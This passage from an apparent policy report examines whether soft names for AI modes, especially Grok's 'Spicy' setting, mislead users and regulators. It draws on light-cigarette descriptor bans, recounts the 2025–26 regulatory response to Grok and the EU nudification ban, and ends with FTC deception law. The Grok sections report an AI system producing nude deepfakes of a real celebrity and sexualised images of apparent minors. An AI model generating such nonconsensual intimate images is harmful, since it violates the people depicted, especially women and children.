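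Congress passed a statute on 22 June 2009, and its rule on words such as "light" and "mild" took effect a year later for products already using them. Manufacturers then had 30 days to stop shipping old packs. Under *Modified risk tobacco products*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains the rule, a tobacco product counts as "modified risk" if its label or advertising uses "light", "mild", "low" or "similar descriptors". A company may still use these words, but only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues an order allowing it to sell the product. To get the standard order, the company must show that the product, as people actually use it, significantly reduces harm to individual users and benefits the health of the whole population.

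The phrase about actual use addresses the main flaw in the machine test. The statute also covers products whose labels or advertising imply a lower risk without using any listed word, so its text could apply to a colour name that smokers took to mean "light". Companies still kept selling cigarettes under colour names, and a court rejected the FDA's attempt to treat a cigarette as a new product when only its label had changed.

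### Britain after one year and after two

*What Happened to Smokers' Beliefs about Light Cigarettes* (Borland, Fong and colleagues, 2008) is the most informative study of the European ban. It compares British smokers with smokers in three countries that had no ban when it began. The researchers surveyed 15,450 smokers in total, in four annual telephone surveys. They asked how strongly respondents agreed that light cigarettes were less harmful, gave smokers less tar and made quitting easier, and combined the answers on a five-point scale.

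The table shows how agreement with the false beliefs changed from late 2002, adjusted for age, income, smoking habits and other characteristics. Negative numbers mean that fewer people held these beliefs, or that people held them less strongly.

| Country | Mid-2003 | 2004 | Late 2005 | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +0.033 | −0.154 | −0.050 | Ban and television campaign from September 2003 |
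| US | +0.033 | −0.035 | −0.103 | No ban, but prominent lawsuits |
| Australia | +0.042 | +0.010 | −0.069 | Words began to leave packs during the last survey |
| Canada | +0.007 | +0.040 | +0.001 | No ban |

Borland and colleagues concluded that removing the words "light" and "mild" was not a major factor in correcting smokers' false beliefs, at least in the first two years. By 2004, British smokers' false beliefs had weakened by 0.154 points, far more than any other group's. A year later, about two thirds of that improvement had gone, and American smokers, who could still buy packs marked "light", had improved twice as much as British smokers.

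The estimated effect of Britain's ban depends on the comparison country. False beliefs fell by about 0.05 points more in Britain than in Canada, where they hardly changed, but by about 0.05 points less than in the United States. Neither comparison isolates the ban's effect. American smokers were hearing about lawsuits over light cigarettes, and some manufacturers had added notices saying that these cigarettes were no safer. The American figures therefore don't prove that the British ban had no effect, but they do show that beliefs can improve as much without a ban.

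All of these changes were small. Before the ban, British smokers' agreement was 0.476 points higher than Canadian smokers'. At its largest, the British improvement was about a third of that gap.

Some smokers of regular cigarettes switch to light ones for health reasons, and the ban might have discouraged them. Borland and colleagues examined the limited evidence on this in the 2003 and 2004 surveys and found no sign that British smokers were switching less than smokers elsewhere.

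Cummings and colleagues extended the work to seven surveys and 21,613 smokers, and similarly found that false beliefs fell only briefly after the British and Australian bans. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol' and equivalent product labelling*, a systematic review of several kinds of label, found only two studies that measured beliefs before and after cigarette descriptor bans. False beliefs fell after the ban in both studies, but in one they later returned to their old level.

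### The American ban

American smokers had fewer false beliefs to correct. In *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, a survey of 678 smokers conducted shortly after Congress passed the statute, 20% agreed that light cigarettes were less harmful and 70% disagreed. About 24% thought light-cigarette smokers took in less tar.

Yong, Borland and colleagues (2016), in *US smokers' beliefs, experiences and perceptions of different cigarette variants*, followed American smokers through nine surveys from 2002 to 2013, with 7,072 people in all. They combined smokers' beliefs about harm and tar into one score on a five-point scale. Agreement fell by about 0.27 points between 2002 and 2006, before the 2010 ban, then rose by about 0.07 by 2008. In the first survey after the ban, it was almost the same as in 2008.

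Yong and colleagues found no clear effect of the ban, but this is weak evidence that it had none. They estimated that beliefs changed by −0.05 points after the ban, with a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.09. An improvement as large as Britain's in its first year falls within that range. The researchers also had no comparison country and stopped asking these two questions after the 2010–11 survey. Tar figures had disappeared from American packs shortly before the descriptors, which makes the effect of the words harder to isolate.

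The only question about harm that continued to 2013 was whether smokers thought their own brand was less harmful than others. 12% said it was, which Yong and colleagues equate to about 5 million people. The share had been stable since 2007. But smokers weren't asked which other brands they had in mind, so some of their answers may not have been about light cigarettes.

Many smokers may not have noticed the change. Shortly after the ban took effect, researchers in Philadelphia surveyed 266 participants in laboratory studies of smoking. Fewer than half of the 76 who smoked light cigarettes had noticed any change to their packs. The sample was small and local, but removing a word from a pack seems unlikely to correct the beliefs of smokers who don't notice it's gone.

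Alpert and co-authors looked at what people bought and smoked. Cigarettes with low machine readings for tar held between 50% and 60% of the market from 1998 to 2013, and the ban made no detectable difference to that share. In a large national survey, the share of current smokers who reported smoking light, medium or ultralight cigarettes averaged 61.6% before the ban and 56.4% after it. This share was already declining, and once the researchers accounted for the trend, they found no additional effect of the ban.

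That finding depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. In the raw figures, the share smoking full-flavour cigarettes did rise, from 39.7% in 2010 to 43.8% in 2011. Some smokers may have switched, while others may have smoked the same cigarettes and described them differently once the pack no longer said "light". The sales figures make the second explanation more plausible because they don't depend on how smokers describe their cigarettes.

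The evidence on new smokers is the most relevant to AI products, because most people who see a mode's name are new to the mode, but it is also the least precise. Alpert and co-authors estimated that the odds of a new smoker starting on light cigarettes rather than full-flavour ones were 1.13 times as high after the ban, with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.76. The odds could therefore have fallen by about a quarter or risen by about three quarters. For 12- to 17-year-olds, the estimate was 1.26, with a similarly wide interval. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether removing an attractive word keeps newcomers away.

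Mercincavage, Albelda and colleagues (2022), in *Shedding 'light' on cigarette pack design*, tested 240 daily Marlboro smokers in a laboratory years after Marlboro Lights had been renamed Marlboro Gold. Gold smokers were more likely than smokers of the regular red packs to believe, wrongly, that their cigarettes had less tar and nicotine, and they rated their cigarettes as weaker and less harsh. The two groups did not differ detectably in the nicotine by-products in their urine, or in how much a cigarette raised the carbon monoxide in their breath. Only 49 of the participants smoked Gold, which was enough to show a clear difference in beliefs, but the experiment could have missed a modest difference in exposure.

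### A more favourable result from Thailand

Thailand removed "light" from cigarette packs in 2007. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Effectiveness of the Removal of the "Light" Descriptor* reports surveys of smokers from 2006, 2008 and 2009. After the removal, fewer smokers believed that light cigarettes were less harmful, and this belief declined most among people with lower incomes and less education. Fewer also believed that light cigarettes were smoother.

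The Thai study is the best evidence that a ban can work. Beliefs improved more among poorer smokers, perhaps because they had seen less health information and so relied more on the pack. But the study compared Thai smokers only with themselves at an earlier date. Borland and colleagues' figures for the United States show how far beliefs can shift over a few years without a ban, so some of the Thai improvement might have happened anyway. The last survey also came only two years after the change.

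A naming rule for AI products could also affect some people more than others. Developers who read a coding agent's documentation probably learn little from a setting's name, but a parent who glances at a child's phone may see only the name.

### Gold, silver and smooth

Manufacturers mainly responded by replacing the banned words with colours, numbers or new words that carried the same message. In Britain, Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, Embassy replaced "Mild" with "Blue", and Silk Cut replaced "Ultra" with "Smooth". In the United States, Marlboro Lights also became Gold, and Marlboro Ultra Lights became Silver. Before the American ban took effect, Philip Morris sent retailers a flyer matching the old names to the new ones, as Myers described at the time. The company also put a notice on Marlboro packs telling smokers that the cigarettes were the same, until the FDA stopped it.

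In 2009, 35 Marlboro, Camel and Newport varieties had "light" or a similar word in their names, and 3 had "blue", "gold" or "silver". By 2011, none used the banned words and 33 used the colours. The cigarettes themselves hardly changed. Alpert and co-authors found that after the ban, average ventilation rose by 1.4 percentage points in the former lights and did not rise in the former ultralights.

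A year after the American ban, about nine in ten smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand, and 68% correctly named the main colour of its pack. Those answers show that smokers could find their cigarettes, but not that they believed gold packs were safer. Full-flavour smokers, whose packs had not changed names, were better at naming the colour (80%) than ultralight smokers (52%).

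Yong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that pack colours partly replaced the old words as a guide for smokers. After the ban, more smokers of light and ultralight cigarettes said that pack colour was useful for judging taste. In 2013, 45% of smokers of lights said so. About a third of all smokers surveyed in 2010–11 thought that "smooth" on a pack meant some form of light, mild or low-tar cigarette.

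Unlike "gold", which took its meaning from "light", some words and colours suggest mildness without a retailer having to explain them. In interviews at three US research centres in 2018 and 2019, 88 smokers aged 18 to 39 ranked descriptors and colours by how harmful they seemed. Half chose "mellow" as the least harmful of nine taste words, and nobody chose it as the most harmful. Among colours, 53% ranked white as the least harmful, while nearly everyone ranked either red or black as the most harmful. A regulator with a list of banned words would have to keep adding to it, and would struggle to ban a colour such as white.

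*The policy implementation playbook*, a review of how tobacco companies respond to new rules, documents other tactics. Companies registered trademarks that contained the misleading words, stockpiled old packs before bans took effect, and chose replacement words such as "subtle" and "superfine". In several regions, shops kept selling packs with the banned words.

### Smoke that still felt milder

Substitution is probably only part of the explanation. Even if the companies had chosen meaningless names, smokers would have noticed that some cigarettes felt easier on the throat.

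In a 2010 survey of 1,753 South Korean smokers, the odds of believing that light cigarettes were less harmful were about 45 times as high among those who thought they were smoother. *The importance of the belief that "light" cigarettes are smoother* reports that this was by far the strongest predictor of believing they were less harmful. The survey asked both questions at the same time, so it can't show which belief came first. The word "light" might well have led people to both beliefs. But it is also plausible that the smoother feel made light cigarettes seem less harmful, since their ventilation holes do make the smoke less harsh.

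After the ban, the belief that light cigarettes were smoother declined slightly in Britain and by about as much in the other countries. This is what one would expect if smokers formed the belief by smoking the cigarettes and the word "light" only reinforced it.

Yong and colleagues therefore suggest regulating how manufacturers design cigarettes, including the ventilation holes. That would be a conduct rule. They also support standardised packaging, which would address the substitute colours. Alpert and co-authors recommend plain packs and an end to descriptors for varieties within a brand, and mention that Uruguay allows each brand only one variety. A rule like Uruguay's makes substitution much harder because a brand no longer has a second variety for a new name to distinguish.

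### The campaign ended and the ban stayed

Publicity is the other likely reason for the temporary improvement in Britain. A prominent television campaign accompanied the ban and told smokers that all cigarettes were equally dangerous, whatever the label said. A short reminder followed a few months later, and the campaign ended within the first year. The false beliefs became more common again while the ban was still in force. If removing the words had caused the improvement by itself, it should have lasted as long as the words stayed off the packs.

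American smokers' beliefs followed a similar pattern before any ban. They improved during several years of well-publicised lawsuits, then slipped back somewhat as the cases left the news. The United States later introduced a ban without a public education campaign, and beliefs did not clearly improve afterwards.

There are two problems with crediting publicity alone. British newspapers and broadcasters had discussed the coming ban for 18 months, yet British beliefs had not improved by mid-2003. Perhaps general discussion does little and only direct advice to smokers works. The second problem is that the campaign and the ban started together, so nobody can tell what the campaign would have done while packs were still labelled "light". The FTC's experience suggests that official advice is less effective when the product carries the opposite message, so a ban might make a campaign more effective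 even if the ban achieves little alone. Borland and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the role of publicity and could not demonstrate it.

An agency that bans the name of an AI mode should survey users before the change, after one year, and again after at least two years. If it stops at one year, it could mistake the effect of the news coverage for the effect of the rule. The surveys should also cover a similar product whose name has stayed the same.

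### How far the analogy holds for "Spicy"

"Light" falsely implied that a cigarette was less harmful, whereas "Spicy" correctly implies that Grok has fewer limits in that mode. The cigarette studies tested whether removing a false reassurance corrects a false belief, so they are directly relevant to the complaint that "Spicy" is too mild a word for what the mode produces. They provide little evidence on the complaint that the name attracts people, including teenagers, beyond the imprecise figures on new smokers.

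Light cigarettes produce smoke that feels smoother, which seems to confirm smokers' false belief that they are less harmful. In contrast, people who use an AI mode should quickly correct false beliefs about its visible content. An adult who opens "Spicy" expecting mild flirtation and gets nudity learns within seconds that the name was an understatement. Parents who have only heard of the mode would not learn this.

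Other properties of a mode are harder to see, which makes the comparison with cigarettes much closer. A coding agent that asks for fewer approvals feels smoother to use. If it works for three weeks without deleting anything important, the user may conclude that it is safe, even though a rare and serious error remains possible. A distressed user may never discover that a permissive mode has stopped showing helpline messages. A pleasant experience could support these false beliefs, as mild smoke did, and renaming the mode would not change the experience. No study appears to have tested this in AI products, but it follows from the same mechanism.

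The names most like "light" are those that imply safety or competence. "Kids Mode" leads parents to expect less sexual content, and "Professor" may lead users to expect more accurate answers. If the mode doesn't meet those expectations, its name is a false reassurance about something users can't easily check. However, a company can make the name "Kids Mode" accurate by improving the filter, while cigarette manufacturers would have had to design a less harmful product to make "light" accurate.

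AI companies could replace a banned name even more easily than cigarette companies, which had to print new packs and explain the change to shops. An AI company could rename its "Spicy" mode overnight, put a chilli pepper on the button, and rely on the press to tell users the old name. If the ban also covered "similar descriptors", the regulator would have to decide whether the pepper was one. The US tobacco statute includes that phrase, but companies still sold cigarettes in gold and silver packs.

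On the other hand, smokers had decades to learn what "light" meant, while xAI introduced "Spicy" only in 2025, so an early rule would have fewer habits to undo. Borland and colleagues thought the British ban might work better over time as new smokers grew up without the word, though they doubted this would happen while the cigarettes still tasted different.

AI modes also differ from cigarettes in a way that limits how far a regulator should copy the stricter cigarette rules. No ordinary cigarette was safer than another, so smokers lost nothing of value when the distinctions between varieties disappeared. AI modes differ in what they allow, so a parent who wants the strictest setting, or a developer who wants an agent to ask before it deletes files, needs names that show how the modes differ. Plain packaging for AI modes, with labels such as "Mode A" and "Mode B", would remove the information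 in "Explicit" as well as the attraction of "Spicy".

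## Do mild names make regulators more tolerant?

A mild name could also make a feature seem less urgent to the officials who decide whether to act against a product, because they often hear the name before they see what the feature does. Grok's "Spicy" setting is the best-documented test of this idea among AI products, and it offers little support. A European official mocked the name, but the formal cases that followed concerned images and safeguards. Still, the groups that complained to US authorities in August 2025 were asking again for an investigation in January 2026, and nobody knows whether a blunter name would have led to one sooner.

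### What the hypothesis predicts

Two image generators could have the same output, safeguards and number of users, and fall under the same law, but one calls a setting "Spicy" and the other calls it "Nude". The hypothesis is that officials will, on average, consider "Spicy" less serious and will therefore open a case later or settle for a lighter remedy. Both parts must be true, because an official might think "Spicy" sounds harmless and still investigate promptly because the law requires it.

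The best evidence that mild names make regulators more tolerant would be a longer delay between the first credible report of harm and the first formal step for mildly named products, after accounting for other differences. Internal notes showing that staff set a complaint aside because the feature sounded trivial would also help. Equal delays would count against the hypothesis, and shorter delays for mild names would count against it more heavily. A long delay in a single case proves very little, since regulators are slow with products of every name. Similarly, an official's complaint about a name does not show that the name prompted the action.

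Playful names and bland ones may also affect regulators differently. "Spicy" is memorable and easy to put in a headline, whereas "Custom", another of Grok Imagine's settings, gives an official no reason to look more closely. The hypothesis seems more plausible for bland names, but the Grok case does not test it for them.

### Euphemism, and how officials respond to wording

Soft wording changes how ordinary people judge an action. *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 1,906 US residents rated actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". People judged the actions more favourably when the term was agreeable. They also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and thought better of speakers who used them than of speakers who lied. A company that chooses a euphemism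 may therefore get some of the benefit of a lie with less damage to its reputation.

Milder wording still swayed participants, but less so, when Walker and colleagues told them in detail what each action involved. An official who has spent a month examining Grok's images should therefore be harder to sway with a mild name than one who has read only a complaint's subject line.

Wording can sway officials. In a standard test, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average. A second group sees the same programmes described by deaths, so under the certain option 400 people die. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) gave a problem of this kind to development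 officials at the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. About three quarters of the World Bank staff chose the certain option when the description gave lives saved, compared with about a third when it gave deaths.

Elected politicians showed a similar weakness. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) compared roughly 400 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on a set of decision tasks. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the choices were framed. They also favoured whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, more so than citizens did. If that tendency carries over to enforcement, regulators would lean towards leaving a new feature alone, whatever its name.

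None of these experiments tested a product name, and none had officials decide whether to open a case. "Lives saved" and "lives lost" also describe the same outcome in two ways, while "Spicy" is a vague word for an outcome that officials could examine themselves. Banuri and colleagues also found that group discussion may reduce some of the biases, and agencies usually discuss a case before bringing it. A mild name is therefore most likely to matter early, when one person decides which of many complaints to read closely.

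### August 2025: the launch and the first complaint

xAI released Grok Imagine, including its "Spicy" video setting, on 4 August 2025. The next day, a journalist at The Verge reported that the setting had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she tried it, without a specific request for nudity. By 7 August, the tool was free for all users.

A coalition of fifteen groups wrote to US attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission on 14 August. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), used "Spicy" to identify the feature but did not complain that the name misled anyone. The groups alleged that xAI was facilitating illegal intimate images, had trained its model on people's photos without consent, and had designed a manipulative age check. Grok's mobile app asked for a year of birth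 with 2000 already filled in, so a child could pass by accepting it. The groups described the product more bluntly than its name did, as "essentially a 'nudify' app".

At that point, users could not apply "Spicy" to real photos they had uploaded, but they could generate an image that looked like a real person and animate it. The coalition warned that xAI could remove the restriction on uploaded photos at any time, which would lead to a flood of deepfakes.

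On 5 January 2026, 144 days after the first letter, the coalition's organisers wrote to the same offices again. In *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) asked, "If this does not lead to regulatory action, what will?" and urged them to open public investigations immediately.

These months are the best evidence for the hypothesis in this case. Authorities already had a named celebrity, a published test and a formal complaint, and a harmless-sounding name may have helped them to put the matter off. However, the coalition's letter had told them plainly what the setting did, so anyone who read it did not have to rely on the name. The documented harm was also much smaller than it later became. Most of the output was private, the tool did not yet accept real photos for nude videos, and the letter gave no example of a sexualised image of a child.

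### The new year: images in a public feed

In late December 2025, Grok's account on X began granting many requests to alter photos other people had posted. The Associated Press report *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) gives "put her in a transparent bikini" as an example of a request that still worked on 6 January. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January and found that about 2% showed a person who appeared to be 18 or younger.

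Users got these images by writing to Grok's account in a public feed, whereas "Spicy" was an option in a separate image and video tool. Winters pointed out that this tool at least had some obstacles to using real photos. People could therefore get the output that alarmed governments without ever selecting a setting called "Spicy".

Governments reacted within days. India gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation, and the Paris prosecutor widened an existing investigation. On 5 January, when a journalist asked about Grok, the European Commission's technology spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was offering a "spicy mode" with explicit content, some of it with childlike images, and added, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." The Record's *EU looking 'very seriously' at taking action against X over Grok* reported the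 exchange.

Regnier's remark shows that the Commission had noticed the name and rejected it as a description, but not that the name had prompted it to act. The name had been public for five months, while the images of children and the public outcry were new. Because the name stayed the same from August to January, it cannot explain why the official response changed so much, although it may have limited the response at first.

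It is harder to separate the effects of the output from those of the outrage, because the two came together. The outrage probably explains the speed of the official response. Musk had treated the images as a joke, according to Winters, but this did not offset the outrage, and officials in at least seven countries or blocs condemned the images.

### What the formal cases are about

After the reports spread, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom investigated whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, prevented and removed such content, and kept pornography away from children.

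The Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it would examine whether X had dealt properly with the risk of illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to users' well-being, and whether X had submitted a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The announcement did not mention "Spicy". Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, noted that the Commission could impose measures while the case continued, or accept commitments from X if the company fixed the problems.

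American authorities relied more on the name. The attorneys general of California and Virginia held the marketing of "spicy mode" against Musk's companies, though their underlying complaint was about sexual images.

The table shows what seems to have driven each step. The last two columns are judgments based on public statements, which may differ from what officials said among themselves.

| Date | Step | Main trigger | Part played by the name |
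|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | US groups ask for an investigation | Output and a weak age check | Identified the feature |
| 5 January 2026 | Commission spokesperson condemns "spicy mode" | Output and outrage | Gave the spokesperson a phrase to reject |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens its case | Output and outrage | None visible |
| 26 January 2026 | Commission opens its case | Output and missing risk assessment | None visible |
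| 14 October 2026 | Ofcom narrows its case | Evidence gathered and changes by X | None visible |
| 2 December 2026 | EU ban on nudification tools applies | Output, from many products | None in the rule, though it could serve as evidence |

### Slow progress after a fast start

Neither case had produced a decision by early December 2026. The Commission strongly condemned Grok's images in January and was still investigating eleven months later. A mild name should not cause delay once officials have publicly rejected it, so at least that part of the wait must have other causes.

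The limits of the law are one likely cause. On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI itself fell outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography. Ofcom could pursue X as a social network, but it had much less power over xAI, which built the model and chose the name.

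The Commission's problem may have been that the company gave it too little information. The legal researcher Suzanne Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports for a forthcoming study and found that none of them assessed Grok (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". That description was also mild, and because it appeared in a document written for regulators, it could have reassured them more than the name of a button could. The FTC's tar test, which lent official weight to "light" cigarettes, shows that technical documents can mislead an agency as well as consumers.

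A third explanation is political. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, and X called the fine censorship. A regulator that expects its next decision to cause a diplomatic dispute has reason to be cautious regardless of the product's name.

Ofcom's handling of the case also shows how an agency can avoid depending on names. In February and March, its researchers planned to test X and Grok directly, using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X. This flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had caused public outrage and led to the investigation.

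X fixed the flaw, and Ofcom set aside its work on the child-safety duties without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Ofcom's chair telling MPs a week later that the aim was to change behaviour instead of just imposing fines, and giving X as an early example. That policy could produce mild outcomes for a product with any name. It also depends on the changes working, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters finding that Grok had still generated sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented.

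### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU's main legislative response was a rule about conduct, with no list of forbidden names. The European Parliament and EU governments agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on "nudification" tools to the AI Act, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the ban by the harm to victims, especially women and children, and by the widespread use of such tools.

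The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company may not put such a system on the market in two situations, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full:

- generating the material is the system's intended purpose; or
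- the system's design or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Users break the rule only if they use a system in order to make the material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

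A mode's name doesn't change what it may legally produce. A mode called "Spicy" remains legal if it generates nude images of fictional adults and reliably refuses to undress real people, while a mode that readily undresses them is illegal even if it is called "Portrait".

The name could still matter as evidence. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what the company says in its promotional materials. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates would fall under the first condition almost automatically. If the same app were called "Photo Fun", the authorities might have to use the second condition and show that the output was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate. That takes more work, so a mild name might slow a case down even if no official found it reassuring. The second condition still prevents a company from escaping the ban through careful wording alone.

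Early enforcement has been poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported research showing that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban began to apply. The ten sites had received more than six million visits from the EU in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. Officials use a blunt word for these products, but that alone did not get them taken down. However, a single day is too short for a fair test, and small operators may be harder to reach than a large company with offices in Europe.

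### A provocative name may invite scrutiny

The opposite hypothesis is that the name "Spicy" made regulators less tolerant. A provocative name is easy to remember and to use in a headline, and it makes the company look careless. It can also suggest intent. xAI could hardly have argued that nudity was an accident in a mode it called "Spicy", particularly after an employee had announced that the mode "can do nudity".

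Some of the evidence fits this reading. The coalition put "Spicy" at the front of its first letter, and Regnier's most quoted sentence focused on it, even though the worst images came from another feature. Chan reported that Musk's promotion of Grok as an "edgier" chatbot made the problem worse. American road-safety officials also quickly questioned Tesla about a driving mode called "Mad Max".

A name is limited evidence of intent, though. "Spicy" shows that xAI meant to offer sexual content, which is generally legal for adults, but not that it meant to let users undress real women or children. Other facts bear on that more directly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Winters argued that the images resulted from deliberate product choices, which investigators can establish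 from design records and test results.

The timing also suggests that the name "Spicy" did little to trigger enforcement by itself. The name was in the news from the first week of August, but the large official response came only after Grok's public images in late December. If the name alone had been enough to prompt much enforcement, we would expect more action in the autumn. It probably did help critics describe the problem once there was one.

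Both hypotheses could be true at different stages. A playful name might make a complaint easier to ignore while the harm is small, then make the company look worse once the harm is obvious. If companies notice this, they will probably choose bland names such as "Custom", which have neither effect. Regulators who rely on names to find risky features would then miss more of them.

### How to compare enforcement delays

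The Grok case cannot show whether a mild name made regulators more tolerant, because nobody can observe the same events with the setting called "Nude". The name's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of a famous owner, a dispute between the EU and the United States, and images of children. Relying on well-known cases could also mislead, because if mild names do help features escape attention, the clearest examples are features that regulators never investigated.

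A useful comparison would therefore start by listing permissive modes and similar features across many companies, including those that have faced no action, and testing what each one produces. People who did not know how regulators had responded would then rate each name as bland, playful or blunt. Researchers would measure the time from the first credible public report of harmful output to the first formal step, such as a demand for information or the opening of a case. Measuring from launch would include months when officials had nothing to act on.

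The analysis would need to account for the severity of the output, the number of users, the size of the company and whether the regulator had jurisdiction. Researchers should report the results both with and without an adjustment for news coverage. If a playful name attracts headlines and the headlines bring in regulators, adjusting for coverage would remove the effect that the rival hypothesis predicts.

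Such a study would have to be fairly large. If half the products have mild names and half have blunt ones, the approximate number of enforcement actions needed is

actions = 4 × (z₁ + z₂)² / (ln h)²

where h is the rate at which regulators act on mildly named products divided by the rate for bluntly named ones, ln is the natural logarithm, and z₁ and z₂ are again 1.96 and 0.84. If mild names halve the rate, researchers would need about 65 actions. If they reduce it by a third, they would need about 190. Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms by January 2026, so numbers of this order are possible across several countries, but most of those investigations apparently had nothing to do with AI modes.

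Ofcom's record also shows why matching is necessary. By the time it opened the X case, it had already fined an AI nudification site, a more bluntly described product than "Spicy", for weak age checks. The difference in difficulty between the cases could easily explain why Ofcom punished that site faster. The nudification case was about whether the site had robust age checks, while the X case is about whether a huge platform assessed and controlled several kinds of risk.

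An experiment with officials would be quicker. Staff who sort complaints at consumer and online safety agencies could each rank ten complaints by urgency. The complaints would be identical for everyone, except that one about an image tool would call the tool's setting "Spicy" for half the staff and "Nude" for the other half. About 175 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in how the groups ranked that complaint. The researchers could then show everyone the same description of the tool's output and ask them to rank the complaints again. If this closed the gap between the groups, agencies could require staff to look at a product's output before setting a complaint aside.

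## When can the FTC make a company drop or qualify a misleading name?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a product name that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It usually has to let the company keep the name and add a qualifier. It can order the company to remove the misleading word, a remedy called excision, only when nothing milder would protect buyers. These rules come from cases about flour, lumber, coats and car brakes, and they don't exempt the names of AI modes.

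### The test for deception

In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained how it decides whether a company has deceived consumers. It first looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people, and it need not show that anyone was misled. The FTC takes the meaning of an explicit claim from its wording. For an implied claim, it considers the whole advertisement and can often work out the meaning itself, but when the meaning is less obvious, it needs outside evidence such as a survey, expert opinion or consumer testimony.

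Next, the FTC asks how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. A company isn't responsible for every odd interpretation. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but American bakeries can still use the name. However, a claim is deceptive if it misleads even a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The FTC doesn't set a percentage for this. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

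Finally, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes this for outright claims, implied claims that the company intended to make, and claims about safety. Conduct other than buying counts, so a mode's name could be material even if it only affected whether existing subscribers turned the mode on.

Accurate information elsewhere does not always correct a misleading headline, because people may read only the headline. The FTC is also sceptical of fine print and of corrections that come after the company has attracted the customer. So a company that gives a mode a misleading name can't rely on an accurate paragraph in its help pages.

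### Why a trademark is no defence

A word can be both a trade name and a claim, as the advertising lawyers Mudge, Kaufman and Corbett point out in *Name Games* (2026), though companies often argue that theirs is only a name. Trademark registration mainly settles who may use a name, not whether it misleads buyers. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1946), the Supreme Court confirmed that the FTC can act against a registered trademark, and against a name that the company chose without intent to deceive.

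In its complaint against Truly Organic, a Miami company that sold bath and beauty products, the FTC (2019) listed the words "Truly Organic" among the company's false claims, alongside "100% organic" and "certified organic". The FTC later advised other businesses that a brand name can convey a claim "depending on the context". In this case, the company had repeatedly described its products as organic.

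### From "milling company" to "Cashmora"

The preference for qualifiers began with *Federal Trade Commission v. Royal Milling Co.* (1933). Several businesses in Nashville bought flour from others, blended it and sold it under names such as "Royal Milling Company", and buyers took "milling" to mean that the companies ground their own wheat. The companies offered to print "Not Grinders of Wheat" on their bags and letterheads, but the FTC ordered them to stop using the names. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Supreme Court, agreed that the names were misleading but decided that the FTC had gone too far. He noted that one of the names dated from 1902 and that the goodwill attached to such names was valuable. He concluded that the FTC should not destroy that goodwill if "less drastic means" would work, and that qualifying words beside the name would be enough.

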